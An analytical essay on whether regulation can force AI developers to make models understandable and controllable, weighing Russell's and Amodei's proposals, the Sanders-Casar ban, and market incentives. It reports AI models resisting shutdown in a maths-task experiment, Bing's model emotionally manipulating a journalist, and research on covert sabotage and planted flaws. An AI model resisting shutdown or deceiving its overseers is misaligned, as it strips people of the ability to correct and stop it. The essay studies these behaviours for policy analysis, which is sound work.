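# Can regulation force the development of AI systems that are understandable and controllable?

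## What it would mean to force understandable and controllable AI

Through technology-forcing regulation of artificial intelligence, a government would set legal requirements that no developer can yet meet, to push developers to invent ways of meeting them. The proposals aim to make AI systems understandable and controllable. Interpretability research seeks to make a model understandable by studying its internal workings to explain why it produces its outputs. Controllability is the degree to which people can direct, correct, restrict and stop an AI system, including when it acts on its own. Both properties matter most for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, which a few companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google build. None of these companies can fully explain how its models reach their outputs or guarantee that the models will stay under human control.

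### Why the models are opaque

An ordinary computer program does what a programmer wrote. A food delivery app lets customers leave a tip because someone programmed it to, and another programmer can find and read the code responsible. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, used this example in his April 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability* to show how differently language models are created.

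Developers train a language model rather than writing the rules it follows. They start with a neural network, in effect a very large formula full of adjustable numbers called parameters. They run text through it, have it predict the next word, and repeatedly adjust the parameters slightly to improve the prediction. In *Stuart Russell Testifies on AI Regulation at U.S. Senate Hearing* (2023), the Berkeley computer scientist estimates that training takes quintillions of these adjustments or more, across billions or trillions of parameters. An early version of ChatGPT had 175 billion parameters. Later rounds of training, on sample conversations and people's rankings of answers, turn the word predictor into an assistant, also by adjusting the parameters.

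The developer can examine every parameter, so the problem isn't secrecy. Russell argues that the internals are still largely impossible to understand, so a law that made companies hand over their parameters would mostly leave the regulator just as unable to understand the system. Amodei compares training to growing a plant, in that people choose the conditions but the exact structure that results is hard to predict or explain.

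Interpretability research has advanced since those two texts, but the basic situation remains. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, with contributions from more than 100 experts, states that the way models acquire new capabilities is "often difficult to predict, even for developers" (quoted in Computer Weekly). In July 2026, the Singapore AI Safety Institute's *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* still listed verification, which means assessing whether a system works as specified, as a research priority.

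Judge, Nitzberg and Russell (2025) argue in *When code isn't law* that nobody can directly analyse, specify or audit a deep learning system against regulations, because its behaviour emerges from training rather than from intentional design.

### What "understandable" can mean

In its oldest legal sense, "understandable" means that people can get a reason for a decision that affects them, such as a bank's refusal of a mortgage. Several jurisdictions already recognise this. *Transparent AI* (2025) finds that their frameworks converge on a few demands, including a right to understand algorithmic decisions that affect you. The reason can be short, but it may not be true. An explanation is faithful if it reports what actually caused the output. A merely plausible one may cite something that played no part, and the applicant usually has no way to tell the difference.

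A hospital or employer that buys an AI system needs documentation of what the system is for, how accurate it is, whom the maker tested it on, and where it tends to fail. A company can write all of this from test results without knowing how the system works internally, just as medicine leaflets can describe the uses and side effects of drugs that nobody fully understands.

Knowledge of a model's internal mechanisms is much harder to obtain. People who worry about hidden aims or deception want it because, as Amodei notes, deceit would undermine a test of outward behaviour. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (2026) cites the explainability duties in the EU's AI Act and Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, as signs that such requirements are entering regulation. But it calls the central problem, making credible claims that a model contains no dangerous mechanism, largely unsolved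 even for models whose parameters are public. Even under Article 22, a company can honour one of the safeguards, the right to human intervention in an automated decision, without knowing anything about the model's mechanisms.

Even knowledge of mechanisms comes in degrees. *The Limits of AI Explainability* (2025) applies algorithmic information theory, the mathematics of how briefly something can be described, to explanations of models. An explanation simpler than the model must get some of the model's behaviour wrong, so some combinations of simplicity and accuracy are impossible. A rule that requires "full explainability" without specifying an acceptable level of error is therefore impossible to satisfy. This constrains the wording of laws more than it constrains research. Lawmakers who want to require understanding have to specify how much they require and how much error they will accept.

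### What "controllable" can mean

In everyday use, "controllable" means that a system follows instructions. Customers pay for that, and developers have worked hard on it. In *Position*, Li, Feng and Sun (2026) also require that people be able to halt, override, redirect or constrain a system while it is running, even when this conflicts with its task. A model that handles thousands of ordinary requests well may still fail to stop when an operator tries to interrupt it halfway through a long job.

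An AI system that accepts correction is called corrigible. The standard definition comes from a 2015 paper by Nate Soares and colleagues, which Thorstad (2026) sets out in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*. A corrigible system tolerates or helps its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off. It does not manipulate or deceive them, it tends to repair safety measures that break, and it preserves their ability to correct it as it changes. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) presents corrigibility as a more modest target than teaching a machine all of human morality, since people could still fix a system whose values came out wrong. According to *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026), it remains an open research question whether a system capable enough to resist correction can be corrigible.

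A model can follow instructions and still not accept correction, even in a simple setting. Thorstad describes a 2026 experiment by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues, who gave thirteen models a list of maths problems and told them partway through that asking for the next problem would trigger a script to shut them down. Three models released in 2025 (OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, and xAI's Grok 4) went on to answer further problems in 88% to 95% of cases. Adding an instruction to comply with shutdown reduced this to 2% for o3 and zero for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Thorstad thinks this shows little about catastrophe, because nothing harmful was at stake, the experiment used a single task, and in a follow-up at Google DeepMind the behaviour vanished once the researchers told three leading models exactly how to shut themselves down. That criticism seems fair, but the experiment does show that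 telling a model to follow instructions doesn't settle what it should do when one instruction is to finish the job and another is to stop.

Another part of control is shutdown capability, the technical and organisational means to stop a model from running wherever its developer controls it. This depends on a company's machines, staff and procedures at least as much as on the model. A developer that can cut the power to its own data centre can stop a model there even if it resists shutdown, but even a model that doesn't resist is hard to stop if copies of it run on computers that nobody has listed. Russell's 2023 proposal for a "termination obligation" covered copies for this reason.

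All of these definitions require that the system otherwise pursue its goals competently, as in the philosopher Elliott Thornley's version of the shutdown problem, which Thorstad adapts. Without that condition the problem is trivial, because a machine that does nothing is easy to switch off. Thorstad argues that the technical solutions so far greatly reduce performance. A law that forced controllability would be requiring systems to be both controllable and useful.

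### Rules that force invention and rules that spread what exists

Gerard and Lave (2007), in *Experiments in technology forcing*, define technology forcing as mandating a standard that existing technology cannot meet, to make a firm bear costs that its product imposes on others. The IPCC's *Fourth Assessment Report* (2007) gives the example of a regulator that sets an efficiency requirement for refrigerators slightly beyond what anyone can build today and announces that it will take effect in some years. The delay gives manufacturers time to invent. California set car exhaust limits this way from the 1960s (Miller and Solomon, 2009), and the US Clean Air Act of 1970 adopted the approach.

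Most rules are less ambitious. Ashford, Ayers and Stone (1985), in *Using Regulation to Change the Market for Innovation*, distinguish innovation, the first commercially successful use of a new technical idea, from diffusion, the spread of that idea to firms that did not develop it. A rule that requires every factory to install the best equipment already on sale produces diffusion. Such a rule may do a lot of good, and may be all a problem needs, but it gives nobody a reason to discover anything new.

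Some rules are performance standards, which set a required result and a test for it but let the firm choose the method. For example, US rules for child-resistant packaging allow any cap that passes a test with children and adults. According to the US Consumer Product Safety Commission's *Special Packaging PPPA FAQs*, at least 85% of the children must fail to open the package in the first five minutes, at least 80% must fail over the full ten minutes, and at least 90% of the adults must open it within five minutes.

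A design standard prescribes the method or device itself. The legal scholar Cary Coglianese gives the example of an order to install a hazard warning sign in a certain colour scheme.

Under pre-market approval, a product may not be sold until its maker has shown that it meets set criteria, as with a new medicine. This requirement determines who must prove what, and when. A government can set a standard with or without it. For example, the Commission does not approve packaging in advance; manufacturers certify their own.

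Whether a rule forces new technology depends mostly on how strict it is. A performance standard forces invention if existing technology can't meet it, but if half the industry already does, it only makes the other firms catch up. Design standards seldom force invention, since a device usually has to exist before a rule can specify it. Ashford and colleagues observe that detailed specifications may discourage innovation while they speed up the spread of existing technology.

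None of these forms suits AI well. The Regulatory Review's *The Performance of Regulatory Performance Standards* points out that a performance standard needs a way of measuring performance, but Russell conceded in 2023 that nobody knew how to write a safety criterion that would exclude only the systems posing an existential risk. There was also no accepted safe template to prescribe, as there is for nuclear power plants. Coglianese and Crum (2025) add in *Leashes, not guardrails* that general-purpose models have too many uses for uniform design standards or performance tests, though they make an exception for narrow products such as an AI-assisted braking system, which can take the same test as any other brake.

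### The question, and four ways a requirement can turn out

A legal requirement would force the development of understandable and controllable AI if it produced knowledge and methods that would otherwise come later or not at all. It is hard to judge what would have happened without the requirement. Frontier developers already pay for interpretability research, and Amodei wrote that Anthropic's goal was to reach the point where "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. If such a tool arrived on schedule, a law passed the year before would not have been the cause. Measuring only from the date of a regulation can also miss effects that came earlier. The American manufacturer of PCBs, a group of toxic industrial chemicals, began looking for substitutes when the government first voiced concern, years before any formal rule, according to Ashford and colleagues.

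A requirement can lead to new technology or to wider use of existing technology. For AI, the new technology might be a method of showing that a model has no mechanism for deceiving its operators. Existing technology would be used more widely if, for instance, every frontier developer had to run the safety tests that only the most careful ones run now.

Regulation can also lead companies to produce documents that satisfy the wording of the law without changing their models. For example, a bank might send rejected applicants plausible explanations that don't reflect how its model reached the decision. In *Mapping AI Policy*, Curl and Rozenshtein (2026) warn that a rule nobody can meaningfully enforce may be worse than none because it creates an illusion of oversight.

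Finally, the developer can withdraw the product or never release it. Ashford and colleagues note that a strict enough rule on how a product is made amounts to a ban on the product. People disagree about whether this outcome counts as failure. Russell accepts it, saying "so be it" of a provider that cannot show its system is safe.

The same rule may have different results at different firms, and the regulator cannot easily choose in advance which result it will get. According to the IPCC report, outsiders struggle to know how much technical change is possible at reasonable cost, so standards tend to be either needlessly expensive or too weak to have much effect. Firms may also hold back improvements for fear that the regulator will then tighten the standard again.

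### The main positions

Russell would make developers prove safety before release, and expects such rules to drive research into making systems predictable and controllable. Those who rely on the market argue that customers will pay for understanding, and Amodei says Anthropic hopes to gain a commercial advantage in industries that especially value explanations. In 2025 he advised governments to require disclosure of safety practices, because he thought interpretability was too immature for anyone to know what a mandate for it should require. Others would have courts hold developers liable for the harm they cause, or have governments pay for the research. Coglianese and Crum favour management-based regulation, which requires each firm to run its own risk-management process with vigilant human oversight. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) rejects writing statutes for each new technology, however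 fast technology moves.

*Beyond Benchmarks* (2025) argues that no test before release can assure safety until there are major breakthroughs in interpretability, and concludes that rules built on such tests give false assurance. Russell also thinks that an adequate criterion is missing, but he would have the developer, not the public, bear the consequences of not knowing whether a system is safe.

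## The case for making developers prove safety before release

The case for binding requirements starts from how governments treat other dangerous products. In his 2023 Senate testimony, Russell pointed to nuclear power, aviation, pharmaceuticals and sandwiches, which food safety experts had assured him face far more regulations than AI systems do. He argued that providers bear the burden of proof in all these industries and asked the Senate to treat AI the same way. In a voluntary commitment four days earlier, the major AI companies had listed several kinds of unacceptable behaviour by AI systems but promised only to "give significant attention" to them.

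### Russell's argument, step by step

Russell doesn't number his premises, and he only implies some of them. Written out, the argument goes like this:

1. Sufficiently capable AI systems could do harm that nobody could undo or pay for afterwards, up to and including human extinction.
2. When a product could do great harm, its provider should have to show that it is safe before release, and a provider that can't show this shouldn't sell it.
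3. Frontier developers can't show it today, because they don't know how their models work internally or what objectives the models have acquired.
4. Research could change that.
5. Developers want to sell, so a law that makes sales depend on proof gives them a strong reason to do the research.
6. Such a law therefore leads either to systems that people understand and control or to no release, and either is better than releasing systems blindly.

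Russell supports premise 3 by pointing out that language models learn to imitate people, and people write with aims, such as winning an argument, selling something or persuading someone to marry them. A model that imitates the writing may pick up the aims too, and its developer has no way to find out which ones. His example is an early version of GPT-4 that Microsoft built into its Bing search engine. In one conversation, it produced pages declaring love for a *New York Times* journalist and urging him to leave his wife.

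Good test results don't prove that a system is safe. Researchers in Russell's group found that an average human player could beat Go programs rated more than 1,000 points above the best human by playing in an unusual but legal style. Anyone who had tested those programs only against ordinary play would have thought they were unbeatable.

The safety argument depends only on premises 1 to 3, because a product that is never proven safe stays off the market. The claim that a law would force invention also depends on premises 4 and 5, which are weaker.

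On premise 4, Russell predicts that researchers will eventually develop provably safe AI, which governments can then mandate. He names several lines of work that might lead there, including one that would confine an AI system to provably sound logical or probabilistic reasoning, so that it could not deceive anyone. But he sees no obvious way to fix the problems that come from imitating people without giving up on today's language models as a good route to general-purpose AI. *When code isn't law* holds that nobody can directly audit a deep learning system. If so, a strict proof requirement would push developers to build a different kind of AI rather than explain the kind they have. That would still be technology forcing, but it demands much more than it first appears to, and some companies might prefer to leave the market.

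Premise 5 depends on research being the cheapest way to keep selling, and often it isn't. After the Bing conversation, Microsoft limited every chat to five prompts, after which it wiped the model's memory of the exchange. This contained the problem but didn't explain why it had happened. Microsoft acted without any legal order, but a company threatened with removal from the market could do the same. A requirement forces developers to understand their systems only if they can't satisfy it with patches like this one.

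### Necessary conditions without sufficient ones

A duty to prove safety requires a definition of what the developer must prove, and Russell conceded that no adequate criterion existed. He added that no one could identify the "precursor systems" whose further development might lead to an existential risk. But he argued that lawmakers can write down necessary conditions for safety without knowing the sufficient ones. For example, a legislator who doesn't know everything that makes a car safe can still require that it be able to stop.

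Russell's list of unacceptable behaviour includes a system copying itself, breaking into other computers, guiding people towards biological or chemical weapons, and defaming real individuals. He suggests that another rule might forbid a system from revealing secrets from its training data. A system that does something unacceptable should come off the market immediately, and its provider might also pay a fine.

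The reply is sound but limited. An inspector can recognise a break-in without any theory of how the model produced it. But Russell says that a system could meet every condition on the list and still do harm, so the list is only a minimum standard. He also doesn't discuss the difference between withdrawing a system after it misbehaves and requiring proof before release. Withdrawal is easier to enforce, but it lets the developer sell the system until something goes wrong. To turn the list into a proof requirement, a regulator would have to demand evidence before release that the behaviour won't occur.

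Whether that demand forces new technology depends on how many failures the regulator tolerates. Training on people's rankings of answers makes a model give harmful answers less often, but doesn't eliminate them. If the regulator tolerated no failures, the ban on defamation alone might have kept every such model off the market in 2023. By then, ChatGPT had falsely reported that an Australian mayor had been convicted of bribery, and a radio host was suing OpenAI over an invented accusation of embezzlement. If the regulator tolerated many failures, companies might comply by doing more of the same training and filtering the output. Russell doesn't specify how many failures are acceptable, so his list could be anything from a mild quality standard to a prohibition.

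Russell's long-term goal is much stricter: computer chips that would run only software that came with a mathematical proof of its safety, which the chip could check. A simple first version would check only for the digital signature of an authorised producer, as many web browsers already do. Because very few manufacturers can make the most advanced chips, governments might be able to impose these checks even though they can't police the spread of software. Computer scientists have had a technique for attaching proofs to programs since 1997, but few have adopted it, and Russell calls the switch "a huge lift for governments, industry, and users". It would also require a mathematical criterion for "safe", which is still missing.

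### Amodei's aviation model

In June 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, proposed a milder version in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. He argues that frontier models now resemble cars, aeroplanes and drugs, which the economy needs but which can kill large numbers of people if badly designed or operated. He wants technical testing and auditing modelled on the US Federal Aviation Administration's, with the release of any model that falls short "blocked or reversed". He had earlier supported only disclosure rules, because he thought laws written before the risks were clear would miss them. He now considers the risks clear enough, chiefly because of his company's model Claude Mythos Preview, which he believes proved frontier AI to be a danger to cybersecurity.

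Under his proposal, a qualified third party would test every model above a certain size for four risks, namely cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other dangers. The testers could work for a government agency or for private organisations that the government authorises and inspects (a "regulatory market"). The government could block a release only because of these four risks, and the law would include protections against political favouritism. Companies would also have to guard their models' parameters against theft and report serious incidents promptly.

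Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026), the legislative proposal published with the essay, is mainly for the US federal government. The company says it is more confident in some parts than in others. Quartz (2026) reports that the proposal would cover models trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, if the developer earns more than $500 million from AI or spends more than $1 billion on AI research and development. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*, the government could act against models that pose a "significant risk of catastrophic harm". Fines would depend on a company's global revenue and rise with repeated violations.

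Most of what Amodei proposes tests for danger and requires no new inventions. In cybersecurity and biology, evaluators try to find out what a model can do and what a user can get out of it. A developer whose model fails can add safeguards or try to remove the relevant knowledge, and the threat of a blocked release gives it a reason to do that well. But the developer can pass the tests without understanding the model. The duties on security and incident reporting would mostly spread existing practices, such as hiring people to attack a company's own systems. None of the five elements Amodei lists requires a developer to explain how its model works.

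Testing whether a model can automate research is awkward because developers want their models to be good at it. Amodei says that AI already writes most of the code at major AI companies. A developer could pass the test by making its model worse at research, but it would lose an ability it values highly, so the test is more useful as a warning than as a goal for engineers.

To test for loss of control, evaluators can check whether a model accepts correction in the situations they set up, but passing doesn't show that it will accept correction elsewhere. If the regulator required good evidence that it would, developers would have to invent ways to produce that evidence.

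Whether the regulator would insist depends on whether the developer must show that a model is safe or the government must show that it is dangerous, and Amodei's wording supports both readings. He writes that a model should not go on sale if it fails to meet "high standards of safety", which is close to Russell's position, since an inconclusive test would then prevent release. But his itemised proposal lets the government block a model once it has determined that the risks are unacceptable, so a model with an inconclusive test could be released. Making the government show danger would stop the models that existing tests can identify as dangerous, while making developers show safety would also give them a reason to build better tests, because they couldn't sell their models without them.

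Russell's testimony helps explain a weakness in the comparison with aviation. AI engineers, like aeronautical engineers, used to design systems from components they understood, and could usually predict whether a change would improve a system. Deep learning ended that, so an aviation-style regulator for AI would run tests without the engineering theory that helps interpret the results in aviation.

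Even so, a power to block releases goes well beyond what others were offering. OpenAI had published its own plan eight days before Anthropic's, but the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) notes that OpenAI's evaluator could not stop a deployment. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* reports that the most demanding bills in US states had made little progress by June 2026, while modest ones that mirror industry practice had become law. Laws that mirror industry practice don't force developers to invent anything. Rozen's *Anthropic urges US not to block state AI laws* (2026) reports that Anthropic asked Congress not to override state AI laws unless it passed a "rigorous" federal one.

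Amodei acknowledges that his proposal may soon be too weak. He would accept more aggressive rules if the most powerful systems come to look less like aeroplanes and more like nuclear material that someone could turn into a weapon.

### Bans, and the conditions for lifting them

The Statement on Superintelligence of October 2025, whose supporters include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, calls for a prohibition on developing AI that far exceeds human abilities. A March 2026 draft bill from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders (2026), on halting the construction of AI data centres, quotes the Statement's two conditions for lifting the prohibition: "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and "strong public buy-in". The draft also quotes a 2023 open letter that asked for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4.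 Such a pause could end simply because the time ran out, whereas the Statement's prohibition would last until both conditions were met, so research could in principle help to end it.

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act has no such condition. Sanders, an independent senator from Vermont, and Greg Casar, a Democratic representative from Texas, introduced it on 23 September 2026. It aims to stop "AI oligarchs from building machines humans cannot control", according to *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sanders's office. The bill combines a permanent ban with a temporary pause.

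The permanent ban covers superintelligence. According to Stan's *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (2026), the bill defines this as a system that beats human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, or one that could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. Three weeks earlier, a summary by Sanders and Casar, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, had set a lower threshold, including systems that only match human performance across a broad range of tasks and systems that someone could easily modify to do so.

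The pause would cover work on any system trained with 10²⁵ or more operations, the threshold Anthropic proposed for testing. It would begin immediately and end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. A company would then need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI. It would also have to submit plans before development and get final approval before public release, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). Some violations could bring up to 20 years in prison, as Cappelletti reports in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026).

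The ban is permanent, and the pause lasts until an agency is ready, which could happen without any progress in interpretability or control. The bill could force such progress only through the rules for approval, which the new department would still have to write.

The bill also prohibits systems with any one of six "superintelligence precursor characteristics", which "could lead to" superintelligence, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026). Nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy such a system, even for use inside a company. The list includes the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate AI research, and the capacity to get round restrictions and hack into computers. Roll Call also lists the capacities to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, and to modify the system's own functions.

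With this list, the sponsors attempt what Russell thought nobody could do in 2023, and the list is very broad. Reason, which opposes the bill, points out that the sponsors' press release described today's models as able to hack into computers and automate research on smarter AI. By that description, the bill would outlaw models already in use. The objection seems right, though it will matter only to people who want to keep these models.

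For technology forcing, it matters more that the traits are abilities, whereas Russell's list of unacceptable behaviour consists mostly of things a system does. A developer can comply with a rule against breaking into computers by building a model that reliably doesn't do it, which takes research on control. A rule against the ability to break in doesn't reward that research, because even a perfectly obedient model is illegal if it has the ability. The problem is even clearer with deception, since almost any model that writes fluently and can predict what its reader will believe can produce a convincing lie. A method of verifying that a model has no tendency to deceive would be a great advance in interpretability, but it wouldn't make the model legal.

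The sponsors' summary describes a more promising provision, under which the new agency would supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, such as subverting shutdown commands. If removing a capability made a model legal again, developers would have a reason to learn how to do it and show that the capability was gone. That would probably take a good deal of knowledge about the model's mechanisms.

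### Whether a ban would lead to any research

Companies fund research partly because they expect to sell the results. A permanent ban removes that incentive for the systems it covers, because no evidence of control would ever let a company release one. The ban might therefore stop uncontrollable AI without helping to produce controllable AI. If a developer in another country then built a banned system, there might be no known way to control it.

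Some people who take the danger seriously withhold support for related reasons. Marcus, in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (2026), accepts that the United States may need a temporary pause, perhaps for years, until there are much better ideas about regulation and alignment (making AI systems pursue the aims people intend). But he opposes a permanent ban adopted by one country alone. The bill directs the government to seek international agreements, but its domestic ban wouldn't depend on reaching them.

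Supporters of the bill can answer that they want development to stop. "You hit the brakes," Sanders said of a car racing towards a cliff. Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind who spoke only for himself, told Cappelletti that an existential catastrophe was the most likely outcome of the current path. Anyone who believes that would consider a ban a success if it prevented superintelligence, even if it produced no new knowledge. ITIF (2026), a technology policy think tank, objects that a ban would sacrifice medical breakthroughs, scientific progress and lower costs for families. The two sides disagree about how likely a catastrophe is and how much people would lose by waiting, and evidence about what makes companies innovate won't settle that disagreement.

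The answer is a reasonable defence of the ban, but accepting it means giving up the claim that the ban would force companies to develop new technology. At most, they would need better ways to measure what their models can do, to show that the models they still sold had none of the prohibited traits.

A ban that lifts on proof, as in the Statement, gives companies something to work towards, but a scientific consensus would lift it for everybody. A company that spent billions of dollars on reaching that consensus would also open the market to its rivals, so each company has a reason to let another one pay. Public buy-in is also largely beyond a research team's control. Product-by-product approval, which Russell and Amodei both favour, offers a better reward. A company that shows its own model to be safe can sell it, while rivals that can't do the same have to wait. This works only if companies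 believe the government would keep an unproven model off the market.

Casar has since suggested something closer to a conditional ban. In an interview released in November 2026, which Reason cites, he called for a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement, in which AI designs and builds better AI, "until we have better control on the situation". Research on control could end such a ban. Congress would have to decide what counts as better control. It would also have to define recursive self-improvement, which the September bill that Casar offered as the model mentions once without defining.

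## The case for market incentives, and where they fall short

Developers have commercial reasons to understand and control their models, whatever the law requires. A hospital that lets an AI system handle patients' records wants one that does the job and nothing else, and may pay extra for it. People who trust the market think a mandate would add little to these incentives and could misdirect research.

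### What customers will pay for

In his April 2025 essay, Amodei gave several reasons to expect demand for interpretability. Companies kept AI out of many high-stakes financial and safety-critical jobs because nobody could fully limit what the models might do, and a few mistakes could be very harmful. A developer that could limit the errors would open up those markets. Lenders have a further reason to want explainable models, because the law requires them to explain why they refuse credit. Scientists also want to look inside models, since biologists can learn little about the biology from a model that predicts protein data well.

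Amodei also tried to use competition to spread interpretability research. He wrote that any competitor who disliked Anthropic's plan to profit from this research should invest more in it themselves.

The best precedent is training on people's rankings of answers. Researchers first developed it as a safety technique, but it also made models much more helpful (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024, *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*). No government had to order companies to use it. If "controllable" means following instructions, the market has already produced a good deal of control.

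Cars offer a mixed precedent. Arbel (2026) recounts in *Catalytic Regulation* that Ford offered seat belts for an extra $9 in 1956 and gained no advantage from its safety campaign. "McNamara is selling safety, but Chevrolet is selling cars," Henry Ford II reportedly complained about the executive behind it. Three years later, and nine years before US law required seat belts in new cars, Volvo made the three-point belt standard and let its rivals use the design. Volvo became one of the best-known car brands in the world. But a seat belt protects the person who buys the car, while much of the harm from a frontier model could fall on people who aren't its developer's customers. Customers have less reason to pay for those people's safety.

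Customers also seem to tolerate opacity more than Amodei's argument suggests. Goodfire, which sells interpretability tools, wrote in its February 2026 funding announcement, *Understanding, Learning From, and Designing AI*, that opaque models already write significant amounts of working software and that armed forces already use them. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic took in $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 45% more than in the quarter before. Opacity may still keep AI out of some jobs, but Anthropic achieved this growth with models it can't fully explain.

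### Investment without a mandate

Investors have nonetheless put substantial sums into interpretability. Goodfire announced a $50 million Series A in April 2025, less than a year after its founding, with Anthropic among the investors (*Announcing Our $50M Series A to Advance AI Interpretability Research*). In February 2026 it raised another $150 million at a $1.25 billion valuation. Later that year OpenAI considered buying it for more than $5 billion, according to The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’*.

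Goodfire names the Mayo Clinic, Microsoft and the Arc Institute, a biology research organisation, among its partners. It says it halved how often one language model made things up by using knowledge of the model's internals to guide further training. It also found a new class of biomarkers for detecting Alzheimer's disease by studying a model that the company Prima Mente had built from data on how cells switch genes on and off.

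These are real commercial uses, but they suggest that the market rewards results that can be checked. A customer can check whether a model makes fewer things up, and a biologist can test a biomarker in the laboratory. Nobody can easily check a claim that a frontier model has no hidden tendency to deceive, so that assurance is harder to sell. Techniques developed for the first two uses may also help detect deception, as Goodfire hopes. The funding is still small compared with what developers spend on making models more capable. Goodfire's two rounds total $200 million, while Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion, about 4,000 times as much. This comparison leaves out the interpretability teams inside Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

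Delaney and colleagues collected 80 papers on safe AI development that those three companies published from January 2022 to July 2024, and sorted them by approach. Of these, 39% were about improving human feedback and 24% were about interpretability, and most of the interpretability papers came from Anthropic. Another 11% were about safety evaluations. Only 3% were about building systems that are safe by design, and 1% were about deliberately creating small models that misbehave so that researchers can study them. They found no papers mainly about risks from interactions between AI systems, or about containing a model that might be working against its developer. Their search did not cover unpublished work or some DeepMind research on interacting systems.

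The review also assessed what a company would gain from each kind of research in reputation, compliance with regulation and more useful products. Human feedback did well because it improved the product quickly. The case for interpretability was less clear, because few customers would notice progress, though it could help a company recruit researchers and eventually design better models. A company that expected rules requiring explanations might invest in interpretability to get ahead, but it might also fear that progress would bring the rules sooner. The case for research on stopping models from seeking power seemed weaker still, since it could make them less useful as agents that pursue long-term goals.

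Delaney and colleagues expected three areas to stay neglected without outside help: safety by design, interactions between AI systems, and the deliberate creation of misbehaving models. Their forecast about misbehaving models now looks too pessimistic. Amodei describes an exercise in which one Anthropic team planted a flaw in a model and other teams had to find it. Several succeeded, some using interpretability tools. Companies have also begun to pay attention to containment. In November 2026, OpenAI announced that outside researchers would assess whether its models could covertly work against it and whether its safeguards would detect it. The gap in research on interacting systems mattered a great deal in 2026.

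Even if the market produces the necessary understanding, it may do so too late. In 2025 Amodei strongly expected that interpretability would reliably diagnose problems in advanced models within five to ten years, but he also thought that AI equivalent to "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive in 2026 or 2027. He therefore wanted the United States to restrict chip exports to China. He thought this could give democracies a lead of one or two years, part of which they could spend on interpretability.

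### The argument for waiting

In 2025, Amodei objected to mandating interpretability, arguing that "it's not even clear what a prospective law should ask companies to do". He has since come to support mandatory testing, but his objection still deserves an answer, and later research has strengthened it.

His essay said Anthropic had found that most individual neurons, the basic units of a network, responded to a mix of unrelated concepts. To separate the concepts, researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a technique that looks for combinations of neurons that correspond to a single idea. They found over 30 million of these combinations, called features, in one medium-sized model, and Amodei thought even a small model might contain a billion or more. In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of Goodfire argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that individual neurons are mostly understandable after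 all, and that roughly 90% of those in one open model have one main job. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, took a particular interest in Cammarata's work, according to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye*. Anthropic researchers reported a related finding in November. If a 2025 law had required every developer to map its models with sparse autoencoders, companies might now be spending heavily on a method that the field is reconsidering.

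The International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE) argues more generally, in comments to the White House's science and technology office, that a government that regulates early gives up the chance to learn from how companies and customers use the technology. This loss of what economists call option value is greatest when the technology is uncertain and the rule is hard to undo. A company that launches a bad product loses customers, but a bad regulation remains law. In the meantime, ICLE wants agencies to apply existing laws on fraud, discrimination and product safety, and to gather evidence for better rules later.

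Rules sometimes stay in force after the assumptions behind them no longer hold. US car safety standards, for example, require foot-operated brakes, which make little sense in a car with no driver. In January 2018, General Motors asked for an exemption for a self-driving design. The regulator reviewed the request for 15 months before seeking public comment, and General Motors withdrew it in 2020 without a decision.

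ICLE's main example of a successful delay in regulation is the Commercial Space Launch Amendments Act of 2004. Congress barred the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) from issuing certain safety rules for commercial human spaceflight until 2023 unless a serious incident occurred. Operators had to tell passengers about the risks in writing and get their consent. Two decades later, the United States had reusable rockets and private lunar landers. ICLE credits the law with helping to create the industry but doesn't compare the outcome with what earlier regulation would have produced.

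The details of the act fit frontier AI less well than ICLE suggests. Congress let passengers decide for themselves whether to accept the risk, but the FAA kept its power to license launches and enforce safety standards to protect the general public, who hadn't agreed to any risk. Most people whom a frontier model could harm haven't agreed to it either. The act also allowed rules to be introduced early if there was a serious incident, so even by this precedent the case for waiting is weaker after one occurs.

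Option value can also favour acting early. Waiting does little harm if a government can correct its mistake afterwards, but releasing an AI system that could do permanent damage also removes options. ICLE's argument is strong for credit models and medical software, where regulators can observe errors and fix them, but much weaker for a disaster that nobody could reverse.

### How much a company would spend on its own

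A simple calculation shows when private incentives are enough. Suppose a company is about to release a product that could cause one serious accident, and can make the accident less likely by spending on safety research. The calculation needs five quantities:

- *s* is the amount the company spends on the research.
- *p₀* is the chance of an accident if it spends nothing.
- *H* is the harm an accident would do, in dollars.
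- *a* is the share of that harm that the company itself would bear, through lost customers, repairs and damages.
- *k* measures how expensive progress is. Each *k* dollars of research cuts the remaining chance of an accident by about 63%.

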